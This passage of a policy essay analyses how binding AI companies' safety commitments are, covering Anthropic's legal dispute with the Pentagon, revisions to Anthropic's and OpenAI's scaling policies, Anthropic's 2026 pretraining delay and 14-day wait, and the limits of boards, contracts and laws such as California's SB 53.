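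Hegseth had said at the meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Anthropic's refusal could limit how the military used Claude but not how it used other companies' models.

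The Pentagon's best argument was about who would control exceptions to Anthropic's limits. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of them. If his account is right, an executive could have lifted or kept the limit in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reason to refuse the contract or buy elsewhere, but it is less clearly a reason to bar contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

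The company sued in two courts because the government had used two laws:

| Court | Ruling | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | On August 27, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one designation | Lin ordered a permanent injunction |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | On September 25, judges upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

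The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In its October 13 petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

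Anthropic's leaders therefore kept a discretionary limit under severe pressure for at least these nine months. The two prohibited uses were specific and the dispute was public, so everyone would have noticed a retreat. Anthropic also recruits staff on its reputation for safety, so it had a lot to lose by giving in. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, but Lin attributed this to her earlier injunction, which had suspended some of the penalties. No one asked either court to make Anthropic keep its limits, and Amodei or a successor could still agree to drop them at any time.

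### Promises to stop

Anthropic has been less firm about a promise that restricted its own research. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, that December. Both companies promised to stop in some circumstances and have since revised that promise.

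| Date | Company | Promise to stop | How leaders could relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if models become more capable than its safety measures can handle | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards | By revising the framework; the board could also overrule management's decisions |
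| October 2024 | Anthropic | Pause if it cannot put the required safeguards in place | If a rival reaches a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has defined adequate safeguards | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay development if it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | By judging that either condition does not hold |

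OpenAI said that before using its 2025 exception, it would confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic went further in 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. The company published the change on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but the reasons it gave concerned competitors, not the Pentagon.

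Barkett and colleagues would count revisions that follow competitors' moves and become more permissive as a sign of drift. By that test, both companies' exceptions look like drift. But the companies' argument has some merit. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $100 million of harm to the public. If only one company can build it, that company prevents all the harm by stopping. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, stopping might prevent only $10 million of harm and still cost the company $30 million. A promise to stop that was right in the first case may be wrong in the second, even for a leader who cares only about the public.

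But every company can make this argument about the others. If each keeps its promise only while its rivals are equally careful, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. A rival's safeguards are hard to inspect, so leaders under pressure must judge whether the exception applies, as Lavelle did with "activated against".

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its third level of protection, about a week before releasing the first model it placed under that level. The standard no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. The original standard may have been unrealistic, in which case the change was a sensible correction. The timing is also what Kydland and Prescott would predict from a company that had found its promise too burdensome.

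### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to slow AI development and described steps the company was already taking. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

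Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei presents it as an experiment. For legislation, he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026):

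| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. All these estimates are uncertain and depend on a model of progress that nobody can yet check against the events it predicts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost worthless and wants AI companies to stop altogether.

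The 14-day wait requires more trust than the pretraining delay. The delay was already under way when Amodei announced it, so people had to trust him only about the remaining weeks. The wait is a promise about models that do not exist yet, and Anthropic will have to keep it just when using each new model would be most valuable. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking its word.

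Neither measure has had a hard test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Perhaps investors approved of the caution or thought it would cost little. Either way, a popular six-week delay is poor evidence of what the company's leaders would do if stopping meant losing the lead permanently. Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely, "we would stop". He names no test that would settle the matter, and the people who would have to stop are the same people who would make that judgment.

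### Freedom to correct a bad rule

Company leaders have a good reason to resist fixed limits. They wrote the first safety frameworks in 2023, when researchers had little experience measuring dangerous abilities, and some of those rules were probably wrong. The freedom that let Anthropic drop its promise to pause also let it delay a training run when no rule required it to.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether leaders who change a safety limit are correcting it or breaking a promise. Leaders give plausible reasons in both cases, and both kinds of change tend to happen when the limit starts to cost money, since that is when leaders reread it. A limit that leaders can lift therefore shows outsiders what those leaders intend now, but gives little assurance that it will still be in place when outsiders need it.

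Kydland and Prescott suggested a compromise for economic policy in which legislators could change the rules, but only with a two-year delay. An AI company could use a shorter delay, with stricter limits applying at once and looser ones after six months. Its leaders could still correct a mistake, but they could not loosen a limit in the week when it was about to stop a release. Six months is a long time in AI, and a company with a bad rule would lose business while it waited. The company would also need someone other than its leaders to enforce the delay, or they could abolish it.

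### What could bind the leaders

A contract can bind a company's leaders only as long as the other party wants to hold them to it. Anthropic's contract limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and the Pentagon wanted that limit removed. If Amodei had agreed, no one else could have used the contract to object. A company could instead sign a contract with a party that wants the limits kept, such as a charity that would receive a large payment if the company broke them.

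Boards have more formal power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the authority to remove him but could not keep him out when staff and investors objected. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent has had the authority to halt releases, under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That authority might not have prevented the July 2026 break-in, which came from an internal test rather than a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the board approves changes to the scaling policy. The 2026 revision still went through. The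 directors may have agreed with it, but a board adds little protection if it shares management's view of the race.

Laws have begun to restrict leaders, but only loosely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's safety promises binding, but the company can still change them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is too little to change the decision of the company in the example above, which had $30 million at stake.

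Amodei goes further, proposing that the government be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have the government decide than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. In the meantime, Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They could check whether the company waits 14 days, although Anthropic gave them this access voluntarily.

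The Pentagon dispute shows the risk of relying on the state to enforce safety limits. The government tried to punish Anthropic for keeping a limit and threatened to use a law to override it. A limit written into a statute would still be harder for a company to drop than its own policy. No contract, board or statute is publicly known to have made a leading AI company keep a safety limit that its leaders had decided to drop.
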